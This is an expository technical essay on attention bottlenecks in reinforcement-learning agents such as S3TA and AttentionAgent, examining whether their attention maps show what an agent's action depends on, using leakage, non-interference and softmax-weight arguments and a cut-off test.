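# Does an attention bottleneck restrict what an agent's decision depends on?

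## The attention bottleneck and two agents built around one

An attention bottleneck is a component of a neural network that sits between an agent's view of its surroundings and the part that chooses its actions. It gives each position in the image a weight, and its designers intend the rest of the agent to receive the current image only through those weights. Researchers usually draw the weights over the frame as bright and dark areas to make an attention map, which many of them read as a record of what the agent used when it acted. Most work on such agents uses video games. Two agents, S3TA from 2019 and AttentionAgent from 2020, represent the two main ways of building the bottleneck.

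### An agent that plays from pixels

In reinforcement learning, an agent improves by trial and error. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) describes the usual cycle, in which the agent receives an observation, takes an action, and gets back a reward and a new observation, until the episode ends. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. Learning adjusts the policy to raise the return, which is the sum of future rewards, with later rewards counting for less. In an Atari game, the observation is a frame of the screen, the actions are joystick moves, and the reward comes from the score.

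Many agents also learn a value estimate, a prediction of the return from the present situation. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the common arrangement, in which an "actor" chooses actions and a "critic" evaluates them. The critic's estimates guide the actor's updates. The two often share most of their network and separate only at the last layers.

A convolutional network normally sits between the pixels and the policy. It slides small filters across the image, using the same weights at every position, so its output is also a grid, but coarser than the image. Each cell holds a vector of features that describes one neighbourhood of the frame. In a conventional agent, further layers take in the whole grid and turn it into action probabilities. Anything on the screen can therefore affect the action, and the architecture doesn't indicate which parts did.

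A single frame rarely gives an agent enough information to choose an action. For example, a still picture of a ball does not show which way the ball is moving. DQN, the agent that made Atari a standard test, read the last four frames to get around this. Sorokin, Seleznev and colleagues (2015) point out in *Deep Attention Recurrent Q-Network* that DQN therefore could not master games that require remembering anything older. A recurrent network removes the fixed window by carrying a memory vector, its recurrent state, from one time step to the next. The usual choice is the LSTM (long short-term memory), in which learned gates control what the state keeps and drops.

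### Soft and hard attention

An attention module uses three kinds of vector, called keys, values and queries. Each cell of the grid supplies a key and a value. The query has the same length as a key and comes from elsewhere in the network or from the image itself. The module takes the inner product of the query with each key, which gives each cell a score that is high where key and query match. A softmax then exponentiates the scores and divides each exponential by their sum, which gives attention weights that are positive and add up to one.

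In soft attention, the module multiplies every value by its weight and adds up the products. Every cell contributes, though perhaps very little, because the weights come from exponentials, which are never exactly zero. In hard attention, the module picks one or more positions and discards the rest. *Show, Attend and Tell* (2015), a paper on writing captions for images, compared the two and noted that the soft version is smooth and differentiable throughout, so standard backpropagation can train it. According to *Attention Mechanisms in Computer Vision* (2021), a weight in the captioning model is the relative importance of a location under soft attention, and the probability that the location is the right place to look under hard attention. Hard attention appeals to anyone who wants to know what a network used, because the decision rests on only a subset of the pixels. However, *Saccader*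 (2019) notes that such models are difficult to train with gradients.

Sorokin and colleagues applied both soft and hard attention to Atari games in 2015, and their agent is the precursor of the two agents described next. A convolutional network turned an 84 by 84 frame into a 7 by 7 grid with 256 features per cell. A small attention network scored each of the 49 cells from the cell's features and the LSTM's previous state, then passed a single vector of 256 numbers to the LSTM. The soft agent computed this vector as a weighted sum of the cells' features. The hard agent sampled one cell instead, and its sampling was trained with a policy-gradient rule that makes a choice of cell more likely if it led to higher reward.

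Both agents beat DQN on Seaquest, a submarine game, where the soft agent scored 7,263 and the hard agent 3,005, against 1,284 for DQN. Both did much worse than DQN on Breakout, where the soft agent scored 11 and the hard agent 20, against 241 for DQN. On Seaquest, the hard agent failed to learn that the submarine has to surface regularly to survive, which Sorokin and colleagues attributed to the training rule settling into a local optimum. They presented the attention weights as a separate benefit, a display of the regions that the agent "is focusing on when making decisions".

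### S3TA

Mott, Zoran and colleagues built a much more capable soft-attention agent at DeepMind, described in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents* (2019). The agent is named for its soft, sequential, spatial, top-down attention, according to *Visual Attention Methods in Deep Learning* (2022). One time step runs as follows.

The frame $X(t)$, 210 by 160 pixels in colour, enters a "vision core". This is a short stack of convolutional layers followed by a ConvLSTM, a variant of the LSTM whose state is itself a grid of features, so that its memory keeps the layout of the screen:

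$$O_{\text{vis}}(t),\; s_{\text{vis}}(t) = \text{vis}_\theta\big(X(t),\, s_{\text{vis}}(t-1)\big)$$

The output $O_{\text{vis}}$ is a grid of 27 by 20 cells with 128 channels in each. (The paper's main text gives the stack three convolutional layers and its appendix lists two. The strides in the appendix, 4 and then 2, do produce a 27 by 20 grid.)

The agent splits the 128 channels of each cell into a key of 8 numbers and a value of 120. To both it attaches the same 64 fixed channels, the spatial basis, which encode where the cell lies. Each of these channels is a product of one wave running down the grid and one running across it, for example

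$$S_{(u,v)}(i,j) = \cos\left(\frac{\pi\, i\, u}{h}\right) \times \cos\left(\frac{\pi\, j\, v}{w}\right)$$

where $i$ and $j$ are the row and column of the cell, $h$ and $w$ the height and width of the grid, and $u$ and $v$ the two frequencies. With four even and four odd functions along each axis there are 8 × 8 = 64 combinations. The basis is necessary because the agent is about to add up values over the whole grid, and a sum comes out the same however the cells are arranged. With it, a full key has 72 numbers and a full value 184.

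The queries do not come from the frame. A three-layer network $Q_\psi$ computes four of them, one for each attention head, from the state that the policy LSTM had at the end of the previous step:

$$q^1, \dots, q^4 = Q_\psi\big(s_{\text{LSTM}}(t-1)\big)$$

This is what Mott and colleagues mean by "top-down". The agent's memory settles what to look for before the new frame has any say. Each query then meets every key $K_{i,j}$, and a softmax over all 540 cells turns the scores into the attention map $A^n$ of head $n$:

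$$\tilde A^n_{i,j} = \sum_l q^n_l K_{i,j,l}, \qquad A^n_{i,j} = \frac{\exp(\tilde A^n_{i,j})}{\sum_{i',j'} \exp(\tilde A^n_{i',j'})}$$

Finally the head multiplies the values by the map and sums over the grid. The result is its answer vector, with one entry for each channel $c$:

$$a^n_c = \sum_{i,j} A^n_{i,j} V_{i,j,c}$$

Keys and values both carry the spatial basis, so a head can search by content or by location. A query with zeros in its spatial channels finds a kind of object wherever it is, and the spatial channels of the answer give its position. If the zeros are in the content channels instead, the query selects a place and the answer describes what is there. A query can also combine content and location, for example to find enemies in the top left corner.

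A small two-layer network combines the four answers with the four queries, the previous action and the previous reward, and passes the result to the policy LSTM. The LSTM has 256 units, and its output gives both the policy and the value estimate. The vision core produces 540 × 128 = 69,120 numbers for each frame, while the four answers together hold only 736, of which 256 encode position. Mott and colleagues call the sum over positions "a severe spatial bottleneck" and expect it to push training towards focused attention maps, since a diffuse map would blur the values together.

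They trained a separate agent on each of 57 Atari games and reported human-normalized scores. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) defines this score as $(A-R)/|H-R|$, where $A$ is the agent's score, $R$ is that of random play and $H$ is that of a human expert, so 0% matches random play and 100% matches the human. S3TA reached a median of 407.1%. A feedforward baseline with a deeper vision network and no bottleneck reached 284.5%, and the same baseline with an LSTM on top reached 45.0%. The means were proportionally closer, at 1,649.0%, 1,479.5% and 1,222.0%, respectively.

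Scores on single games vary widely around these figures. On Amidar S3TA scored 1,138.9% and the feedforward baseline 50.9%, while on Chopper Command S3TA scored 12.3% and the baseline 5,885.2%. The absolute scores are also old. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) puts the mean of later agents such as LBC above 10,000%, and Lintunen and Machado now work on the ten hardest games, among them Montezuma's Revenge, where S3TA scored 0.1%. The comparison with the 2019 baselines is still useful because it shows that an agent could play through this bottleneck and stay competitive overall, so its maps at least come from a competent player.

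### AttentionAgent

Tang, Nguyen and Ha (2020), in *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents*, used hard attention. Their agent has no convolutional network. It shrinks the frame to 96 by 96 pixels and slides a 7 by 7 window across it in steps of 4 pixels, which gives 23 positions along each side and 23² = 529 patches. Neighbouring patches overlap by three pixels. Each patch, in three colours, becomes a vector of 7 × 7 × 3 = 147 numbers.

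The attention here is self-attention, meaning that the queries come from the image along with the keys. With the patches stacked as the 529 rows of a matrix $X$, two learned matrices $W_k$ and $W_q$ reduce every patch to a key and a query of only 4 numbers each, and the module compares all patches with all patches:

$$A = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{147}}\,(XW_k)(XW_q)^{\mathsf T}\right)$$

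The softmax acts along rows, so each row of this 529 by 529 matrix sums to one. Tang and colleagues interpret row $i$ as patch $i$ dividing one vote among all patches, including itself, so the sum of column $j$ is the total vote that patch $j$ receives. The agent ranks the patches by these totals and keeps the top $K = 10$. It has no value vectors and never computes the weighted sum that a soft-attention agent would compute next.

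The attention module passes unusually little information to the controller, an LSTM with 16 units. For each of the ten patches, the controller receives only the row and column of the patch's centre, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, which makes twenty numbers per frame. The design would allow richer features, such as a colour histogram of the patch or the output of a convolutional network centred on it, but Tang and colleagues used only the coordinates in their experiments, so the controller never receives the colours and shapes inside the chosen patches. They admit that it is surprising at first that an agent can play this way. Their explanation is that the attention module learns which things in the scene to rank highly, while the controller, trained along with it, learns what to do about their positions.

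This agent also differs from S3TA in that its LSTM gives no feedback to the attention. The ranking depends only on the current frame, so the online version of *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents* describes the attention as "bottom-up".

Sorting patches and discarding most of them leaves backpropagation without a usable gradient, a problem that hard attention also had in 2015. Tang and colleagues avoided it by evolving the agent with CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy). In their setup, the method draws 256 candidate parameter settings at a time, scores each over several episodes, and uses the scores to shift and reshape the distribution from which it draws the next set. Because it tracks how every parameter varies with every other, it suits only small models. AttentionAgent is small enough, with 3,667 parameters: 592 for the keys, 592 for the queries and 2,483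 for the controller. The abstract's figure of "1000x fewer" parameters holds against an earlier agent with 4.7 million, but the factor is about 120 against the paper's other baseline, which has 445,955.

The agent was tested on two tasks. In CarRacing, it steers a car seen from above around a random track. It averaged 914 points over 100 episodes, where 900 counts as solving the task. In DoomTakeCover, it dodges fireballs in a 3D room. It averaged 1,125 points, with a standard deviation of 589, against a threshold of 750. Both tasks require far less range than the 57 Atari games.

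### The claims for interpretability

In their abstract, Mott and colleagues claim "direct observation of the information used by the agent to select its actions". They contrast this with saliency maps, an older method in which a researcher disturbs one spot of the image after another and measures how much the policy changes. They argue that these maps can be hard to interpret and cannot reveal when an agent acts because something is absent from the frame. Their examples include cases of roughly that kind. In Breakout, the attention first spreads out around the ball and then narrows to a point on its path, and the agent moves towards the ball when the ball reaches that point. They call these spots trip wires, and also found them on both sides of the ship in Space Invaders. In Ms. Pacman, the attention moves ahead of the player along the corridors of the maze, and a different path appears when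 it meets a ghost.

These readings are attractive, but most come from watching videos of trained agents with the maps laid over the screen. In their results section, Mott and colleagues are more careful than in their abstract. They concede that the maps "do not necessarily tell the whole story of decision making", but still hold that the maps reveal some of the agent's strategies.

Tang and colleagues write that their agent's policies are "directly interpretable in pixel space". In CarRacing, the ten patches mostly follow the edge of the road and move to the bend before the car turns. In DoomTakeCover, they land on fireballs and monsters, as a human would expect, but also on the status panel at the bottom of the screen, especially the portrait at its center. Tang and colleagues suspect that the controller uses these patches as fixed points for judging the distance to the fireballs. That may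 well be right, but it is a guess, because the map shows only where the patches are.

The boldest wording is in Tang and Ha's 2020 post for Google's research blog, *Using Selective Attention in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, which says the agent "makes decisions solely on these patches, ignoring the rest". The general idea has since become widely accepted. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discusses both agents and lists interpretability among the benefits of attention-based methods, on the grounds that the maps show where the agent is focusing.

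Tang and Ha go further than that. They claim that the agent selects ten patches and that the other 519 play no part in its decision. The claim about the 519 can be false even when the map plots the attention weights correctly.

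## What it means for a decision to depend only on attended regions

An attention map can't show by itself that the dark parts of a frame played no part in a decision. That conclusion takes an argument with four premises, which people who read the maps seldom spell out:

1. Only positions with high attention weight shape the answer that the module passes on.
2. What the network stores at a position describes only that part of the current image.
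3. The policy has no other source of information about the image.
4. Which positions the module chooses reveals nothing beyond the content found there.

If all four hold, the decision depends only on the highlighted regions.

Each premise can fail separately. A position that looks dark in the attention map may still affect the output if its small weight multiplies a large value. A bright cell may hold features that the vision network mixed in from other parts of the frame or kept from an earlier frame. The policy may receive information through a connection that bypasses attention. The attention module may have to process the whole frame to decide where to attend, so its choice carries information about the regions it leaves out. The following sections test these premises.

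S3TA and AttentionAgent are vulnerable on different premises. AttentionAgent satisfies premise 1 by construction, because it discards every patch outside its top ten. However, its controller receives only the coordinates of those ten patches, so its only information about the current frame is which positions the module chose. Premise 4 therefore matters a great deal. S3TA also passes on the contents of cells, but its weights are never zero and both its vision core and its policy have memory, which makes the other three premises harder to satisfy.

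The conclusion that a decision depends only on attended regions is also stronger than the claim that those regions help cause it. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists attention masks among the methods that explain an agent's choice of action, and Mott and colleagues write that built-in attention gives "more assurance that attended regions are indeed the cause" of what the agent does. Both could be right even if unattended regions also affect the action.

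### Four notions of dependence

"Depends" can refer to at least four different quantities. To see how they differ, suppose an agent with soft attention plays a ball game. It follows the ball and ignores the top left corner of the screen, but retreats if an enemy appears there. One of its attention heads detects enemies by their appearance. In the current frame the corner is empty, and the agent moves towards the ball.

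The attention weight describes one step inside the network and does not measure any effect on the action. The empty corner has a weight close to zero because its key does not match a query for enemies.

Some research questions can be answered from attention weights alone. Benabdelouahad, Hacini and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Conditioned Attention*, compared three driving agents with the same architecture and training data but different rewards. An agent rewarded for following its route gave 33.5% of its attention to the route's waypoints. An agent penalized only for collisions and other violations gave them 7.1%, although this figure comes from just 3 scenarios, compared with 50 for the other agent. The two drove almost equally well, with accuracies of 97.26% and 96.73%. These results are evidence that rewards shape attention, but they don't show what the driving decisions depended on,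 a question the researchers explicitly set aside.

Local sensitivity is the derivative of the policy's output with respect to a region's content at the current frame. It measures how much the action probabilities would shift if the region changed very slightly. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025) describes gradient-based saliency maps, which use this derivative. In the imaginary game, a slightly brighter empty corner still contains no enemy, so the sensitivity is practically zero.

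A small perturbation has the same blind spot. When Mott and colleagues checked their maps, they blurred the frame at one point and computed

$$S_\pi(i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \pi(X'_{i,j}) - \pi(X)\rVert^2$$

where $X'_{i,j}$ is the frame $X$ with a blur at point $(i,j)$ and $\pi$ is the policy's output. But a blurred empty corner is still an empty corner.

Attention weight and sensitivity agree in this example, but they can differ. Benabdelouahad and colleagues cite Jain and Wallace (2019), who found that attention weights were often uncorrelated with gradient-based importance. They also cite a reply by Wiegreffe and Pinter, who found the weights informative when properly validated.

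Dependence under intervention holds if some change to the unattended content, with the attended content left alone, changes the action. Write the frame as a pair $(u, v)$, with $u$ the attended part and $v$ the rest, and the agent's action as $f(u,v)$. The action depends on $v$ if there are two versions of the unattended content, $v$ and $v'$, for which

$$f(u,v) \neq f(u,v')$$

In the imaginary game this dependence is easy to expose. If someone paints an enemy into the empty corner, the agent retreats.

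The attention map would probably highlight the corner once the enemy was there, so someone who watched enough video could discover the rule. The map of the original frame is still misleading, since it shows no attention on the corner even though the agent moved towards the ball partly because the corner was empty. A head that searches by appearance leaves no mark on the map when what it searches for is absent. The trip wires that Mott and colleagues describe are easier to read, because the attention rests on a spot before anything crosses it.

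In computer security, a program has non-interference if its public output stays the same whatever the secret input is. Yasuoka and Terauchi (2010), in *Quantitative Information Flow*, define it as $M(h,\ell) = M(h',\ell)$ for all secret inputs $h$ and $h'$ and every public input $\ell$. For an agent, the secret input is the unattended content, the public input is the attended content, and the output is the action, so non-interference means the action does not depend on unattended content. One pair of frames with the same attended content but different actions is enough to refute non-interference, while establishing it requires ruling out every such pair.

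Channel capacity measures, in bits, how much a program's output can reveal about a secret input. It is the largest mutual information between the secret input and the output, given the public input, over all distributions of the inputs. Yasuoka and Terauchi illustrate it with a login program that reports only whether a guess matches a password. With four equally likely passwords, the report reveals 0.81 bits on average, and the program's capacity is 1 bit. A program that prints the password reveals 2 bits, which is clearly worse, though both programs violate non-interference.

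The corner works like the login program. If it had four equally likely contents and one of them was an enemy, whether the agent retreated would provide 0.81 bits of information about the corner. If an enemy appeared in only one frame out of a hundred, the average would fall to 0.08 bits, but the capacity would still be 1 bit. The decision's dependence on the corner can therefore have a low average over ordinary play and still determine whether the agent survives.

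Capacity also cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of possible outputs, as *Model Counting Modulo Theories* (2015) reports. Atari has at most 18 joystick actions, so one action can carry at most $\log_2 18 \approx 4.2$ bits about the screen.

The four-premise argument concludes that no change to the dark regions would have changed the action, which is a claim about intervention. Weights and derivatives are at best evidence for it. Yasuoka and Terauchi prove that a deterministic program is non-interferent exactly when the flow is zero for every distribution of inputs. Capacity therefore gives the same yes-or-no answer as intervention, but it also measures how much information can flow.

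A probe that recovered the contents of the corner from S3TA's answer vectors would show that the information had passed through the attention module, but not that the policy used it. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026), a framework for auditing benchmarks, proves more generally that a readout can recover a quantity from a representation even when setting that quantity to any other value leaves the system's output unchanged.

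### Label leakage and feature leakage

Premise 4 is probably the least obvious, since it concerns the choice of positions and not what the module passes on from them. Research on local feature selection in classifiers has made it precise. A selector network takes in all the features of an example and picks a few, and a predictor network predicts a label from only those few. The picked features then serve as the explanation of the prediction, much as bright regions do for an agent.

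Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, define two ways in which this can go wrong. Let $x_S$ be the values of the selected features, $x_{\bar S}$ the values of the others, $y$ the label and $\zeta$ the selector. There is no label leakage if, for every selection that can occur,

$$p(y \mid x_S) = p(y \mid x_S,\ \zeta \text{ selected } S)$$

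Somebody who sees the selected values, in other words, should learn nothing more about the label from the news that this selector picked them. There is no feature leakage if the same holds for the hidden values:

$$p(x_{\bar S} \mid x_S) = p(x_{\bar S} \mid x_S,\ \zeta \text{ selected } S)$$

Their example has two independent features, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a label that is the sum of the two. The selector follows this rule:

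| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | What the predictor receives | Label $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $x_1 = 1$ | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | $x_2 = 1$ | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | $x_2 = 0$ | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | nothing | 0 |

Across the four cases, the selector passes on three of the eight feature values, so it hides 62.5% of them. The sum requires both features, and the predictor never gets more than one. But each case gives the predictor a different input, so a predictor trained together with the selector can learn which case each input stands for and so recover both features and their sum every time.

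In the top row, someone who knows only that $x_1 = 1$ should give the labels 1 and 2 a probability of one half each. Someone who also knows the selector's rule can be certain that the label is 2, which is label leakage, and that $x_2 = 1$, which is feature leakage.

The predictor could even get the sum right without receiving any values. If the selector picks $x_1$, the sum is 2. If it picks $x_2$, the sum is 1, and if it picks nothing, the sum is 0. The predictor's input identifies one of four equally likely rows, so it carries 2 bits. The choice of feature accounts for 1.5 of these and the value for 0.5. AttentionAgent's controller similarly receives positions but no contents.

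From the two definitions, Oosterhuis and colleagues derive a condition that is both necessary and sufficient for a selector without leakage: the probability of a selection may depend only on the selected values. If two examples $x$ and $x'$ have the same values at the positions in $S$, then

$$\zeta(S \mid x) = \zeta(S \mid x')$$

One pair of examples that violates this condition is enough to prove leakage, and the table contains such a pair. The examples (1, 1) and (1, 0) have the same first feature, but the selector selects only that feature with probability 1 in one case and 0 in the other.

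Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024) give a rival definition in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*. They point out that both the selected values and the selection itself can carry information about the label. They call an explanation "encoding" if the selection still helps to predict the label for someone who already knows the selected values. This is very close to label leakage, but their definition has no counterpart to feature leakage. If a selector's choices reveal a hidden feature that is unrelated to the label, that is leakage as Oosterhuis and colleagues define it, but it does not count as encoding.

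Puli and colleagues also propose a measure of encoding, the average mutual information between selection and label given the selected values. It is zero only if there is no encoding. For the table it is 0.95 bits, with 1 bit in each of the three rows where the predictor receives a value and 0.81 bits in the row where it receives nothing.

The table is contrived, but leakage can also arise from sensible behaviour. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021), which also reports selectors that encode entire answers in their choices, gives a medical example. Suppose a model predicts whether patients with chest pain will die. The level of troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, determines whether the test worth reading is heart imaging (if the level is abnormal) or perhaps a chest X-ray (if it is normal). A selector can check the troponin level and pass on only the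 appropriate image, so the level affects every prediction but appears in none of the explanations. The paper calls such inputs control flow features. The corner in the imaginary game is one, because its contents determine whether the ball matters.

### The action in place of the label

Replacing "label" with "action" isn't quite enough to apply these definitions to agents. Oosterhuis and colleagues assume in their proofs that the selector has no effect on how labels and features are distributed. That is reasonable for a fixed dataset, where the labels exist before anyone trains a selector. An agent violates the assumption for both labels and features, since its action results from its selection and helps determine which frames it sees next.

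An agent could flip a coin to choose whether to attend to the left or right half of the screen, then move towards that half. Its choice would reveal nothing about what is on the screen, but learning that it chose the left would raise the probability of a left move from 50% to 100%. The substituted definition would count this as label leakage, even though hidden content had no influence.

There are two ways to repair the translation. Both treat the trained agent as fixed and consider the frames it encounters during play. The first is to use a label that does not come from the agent's own selection, such as the action an expert with a full view of the screen would take. The definition then applies as written, but it measures whether the selection contains useful information about how to act, not whether the agent uses that information.

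The other repair drops the label and keeps the condition on features. It requires the agent to be equally likely to select a given set of positions in any two frames that agree at those positions. For a deterministic agent with the same memory in both frames, this condition can replace premise 4. If two frames agree at the positions the agent selects in one of them, the agent selects the same positions in the other. The policy then receives the same input, provided the other three premises hold, and the agent takes the same action.

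The reverse does not follow, because hidden content may change the selection while the controller responds the same way to either selection. Leakage is any dependence of an agent's decision on unattended content that the attention map does not show. Selection leakage is leakage in which the choice of positions carries the information. A selector that breaks the condition makes selection leakage possible, but an intervention is needed to establish that the action responds.

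Neither agent satisfies the condition. Suppose AttentionAgent has selected ten patches in DoomTakeCover and a fireball then appears in an eleventh. The eleventh patch would probably enter the top ten and push another out, even though the original ten have not changed. In S3TA, the softmax alone violates the condition, because its normalisation makes every weight depend on the keys of the whole grid. Oosterhuis and colleagues rule out this kind of normalisation in a selector without leakage. Premise 4 is therefore false of both agents as an exact statement. The open questions are how much information about unattended regions the agents' attention choices carry, and how much of that information affects the action.

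### Must a useful selector look at everything?

One might object that the condition is unreasonable, because to find the fireball, a module has to process the patches without fireballs too. If this counts as leakage, every competent selector leaks, and perhaps the definition is flawed.

Oosterhuis and colleagues concede much of this. Suppose a selector must pick exactly one feature, and the features can occur in any combination of values. The condition allows the probability of picking $x_1$ to vary only with the value of $x_1$. But the probabilities of all the picks add up to one, so the probability of picking $x_1$ is also one minus the probabilities of picking the others, and none of those may vary with $x_1$. The probability of picking $x_1$ therefore cannot vary at all, and the selector has to pick blind, with the same odds for every input. They admit that this may seem counter-intuitive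 but say it appears to be an inevitable consequence of selecting without leakage. Their method makes the first pick blind, then lets each later pick depend on the values already revealed.

The proof assumes that every combination of values can occur, but in video games some never do. Suppose a screen has two cells and exactly one ball, which is always in one of them. A selector that processes both cells and picks the one with the ball satisfies the condition. Anyone who sees the ball in the left cell already knows that the right cell is empty, so the choice adds no information. The condition therefore limits what a selection reveals but still allows the selector to process the whole frame.

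Breakout is fairly close to this case, since seeing the ball in one place makes it nearly certain that there is no ball elsewhere. DoomTakeCover is not, because one visible fireball reveals little about how many others are in the room. The protection against leakage also applies only to frames that occur in normal play. If a researcher paints a second ball into the empty cell, the agent may well select different regions, and its action may change too. An agent can therefore have no statistical leakage and still fail an intervention test.

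Where the hidden content is less predictable, the objection correctly explains why a good agent would let the whole screen influence which positions it selects. But part of the reason for the action is then that the rest of the screen held nothing more urgent, and the map leaves this out. According to Puli and colleagues, someone who relies on such an explanation may conclude that the inputs outside the selection are irrelevant, or be baffled when a change in those inputs alters the selection.

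A defender of the maps can still make a weaker claim, that unattended content influences the action only by failing to attract attention. This is true in the imaginary game, where the map of the original frame omits a single yes-or-no fact, that there was no enemy in the corner. When hundreds of positions compete for attention, the map could omit much more information.

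## Small attention weights on unattended regions

The dark parts of an S3TA attention map have small but nonzero weights, so Premise 1, that only positions with high attention weight shape the answer, is not strictly true of soft attention. It could still be a good approximation, depending on how much the dark parts can contribute and whether the agent relies on that contribution.

Softmax weights are always positive because they come from exponentials. *From Softmax to Sparsemax* (2016) calls this a limitation and proposes a replacement function that can return exact zeros. *Learning Visual Question Answering by Bootstrapping Hard Attention* (2018), which Mott and colleagues cite, draws the consequence for images, that irrelevant background can affect the output. (Computers do round. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, a weight becomes exactly zero once its score is roughly 100 below the highest.)

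Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove limits on how small and how large a weight can get. If there are $n$ cells and the highest and lowest scores differ by $\delta$, then in a standard softmax every weight $A$ satisfies

$$\frac{1}{n}e^{-\delta} \;\le\; A \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}e^{\delta}$$

On S3TA's grid of 540 cells, a weight of 0.9 on one cell requires a spread in scores of at least 6.2. The agent can produce such a spread, since Mott and colleagues mention that its scores often differ by very large amounts.

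### How much a dark cell can contribute

Each channel of the answer vector is a weighted sum of the cells' values. If the weights stay fixed and the value at one cell changes by $\Delta V_{i,j,c}$, the answer changes by

$$\Delta a_c = A_{i,j}\,\Delta V_{i,j,c}$$

The weight therefore scales the effect of the value. (In a real frame, new content would usually change the cell's key as well, and with it every weight on the grid.)

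Suppose one head gives a weight of 0.9 to the cell with the ball and divides the remaining 0.1 equally among the other 539 cells, so each gets about 0.00019. A dark cell would need a value about 4,850 times as large as the ball's to contribute as much to the answer.

S3TA's values probably can't get that large. They come from a ConvLSTM, and in the standard version, which Shi, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Convolutional LSTM Network*, introduced for forecasting rain, the output is

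$$H_t = o_t \circ \tanh(C_t)$$

Here $C_t$ is the memory, $\circ$ multiplies entry by entry, and $o_t$ is a gate between 0 and 1. Since the hyperbolic tangent lies between −1 and 1, so does the output. One dark cell can therefore change any content channel of the answer by at most 0.00019. Its contribution can match that of the ball's cell only in a channel where the ball's cell has a value of almost zero.

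Many dark cells changing together can affect the answer more than a single one can. If all 539 had a value of 1 in some channel, they would add 0.1 to the answer, and if they all switched from −1 to 1, the answer would move by 0.2. If their values varied independently, most of the changes would cancel, and the answer would typically move by only 0.004 times the variation of a single cell.

Small weights therefore mostly pass on a rough total. For example, suppose a channel in Breakout is 1 wherever there is a brick and 0 elsewhere, including at the ball. The answer in that channel is then 0.1 times the share of dark cells with bricks. This number is small, but nothing else contributes to that channel, and the next layer can learn a large weight for it. The policy could then respond to how many bricks are left even though the map shows attention only on the ball. Responding to whether one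 particular brick is missing would be much harder.

The way researchers draw the map can hide more than this. In a map with 256 shades of grey, scaled so that the brightest cell is white, any cell with less than about 1/510 of the highest weight comes out black. If the other 539 cells were all just below that limit, the map would show one white cell on a black background, even though the background held about half of the total weight.

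Maps can also overstate a region's importance. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, argue that a position's contribution is the length of its weighted value vector, so a large weight on a short vector contributes little. They found that BERT, a language model, gives large weights to the tokens that separate passages of text. But the vectors at those tokens tend to be short when the weights are large (rank correlation −0.69), so the model takes little information from them.

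*Abstention and Noise Filtering* (Wang, 2026) explains why a model might learn to do this. Softmax weights add up to one, so a head has to put its full weight somewhere even when nothing in the input is relevant. Language models usually put it on the first token and learn to make that token's value small. S3TA could likewise learn small values in its content channels, but not in the 64 channels of the spatial basis, which are fixed. A bright spot on one of its attention maps could then mean that nothing was relevant, and the weights alone wouldn't show this.

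### Heads that spread their attention

The example with 0.9 on one cell describes a sharply focused head. Mott and colleagues plotted the weights of all four S3TA heads for one frame of Ms. Pacman and one of Space Invaders, and in both games some heads were highly peaked and others more diffuse.

The bottleneck's designers remark that a diffuse head can avoid washing out information by putting different information in different channels, because the sum runs over positions and never mixes channels. But their argument that the bottleneck encourages focus depends on the expectation that a diffuse head returns a useless blur.

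Suppose a head gives all 540 cells the same weight, 1/540. One channel responds only to the ball and another only to enemies. With one ball on the screen, the first channel of the answer is 1/540, and with three enemies, the second is 3/540. The policy can still distinguish the ball from the enemies, although the head has averaged over the whole screen. If a third channel responds only to enemies in the left half, the answer also indicates roughly where the enemies are.

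A head like this can pass on 120 separate averages of the screen's content. Its map is faint and even, so it is easy to overlook next to the sharp spots of the other heads. Premise 1 isn't exactly violated, since no cell has a low weight relative to the rest. But if one head highlights everything, we learn very little from a claim that the decision depends only on the highlighted regions.

### The cut-off test on S3TA

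Mott and colleagues tested directly whether S3TA needs its small weights. They took trained agents and set every weight below a fraction $t$ of the head's highest weight to zero, then rescaled the others to add up to one:

$$\tilde{\mathcal A}_{i,j}(t) = \begin{cases} A_{i,j} & \text{if } A_{i,j} \ge t \cdot \max A \\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad\quad \mathcal A_{i,j}(t) = \frac{\tilde{\mathcal A}_{i,j}(t)}{\sum_{i',j'} \tilde{\mathcal A}_{i',j'}(t)}$$

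At $t = 0$, nothing changes. At $t = 0.1$, the head in the first example would drop all 539 dark cells, since each one's weight of 0.00019 is far below the threshold of 0.09, and the ball's cell would get a weight of 1.

They ran the agents 15 times at each setting on four games. The table gives the average score at $t = 0.1$ as a percentage of the average score at $t = 0$. The last column gives a roughly 95% range, calculated as twice the reported uncertainty in each direction.

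| Game | Relative score | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 88% ± 11% | 66% to 110% |
| Ms. Pacman | 89% ± 13% | 63% to 115% |
| Seaquest | 116% ± 29% | 58% to 174% |
| Space Invaders | 98% ± 12% | 74% to 122% |

The test detected no clear drop in performance for $t \le 0.1$. Two of the four averages are more than 10% below the original. Chance could easily explain this, but the test could also have missed a loss of a third of the score in Breakout or Ms. Pacman. The paper's description "broadly similar scores" is therefore more accurate than its statement that performance "does not degrade".

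This is still good evidence for premise 1, and in my view the best that the paper offers for it.

The agents had no chance to adapt to the cut-off, so if they had relied heavily on the dark cells, their scores should have fallen sharply. Leaving the cut-off in place during play would remove the small weights, apparently without lowering the score much.

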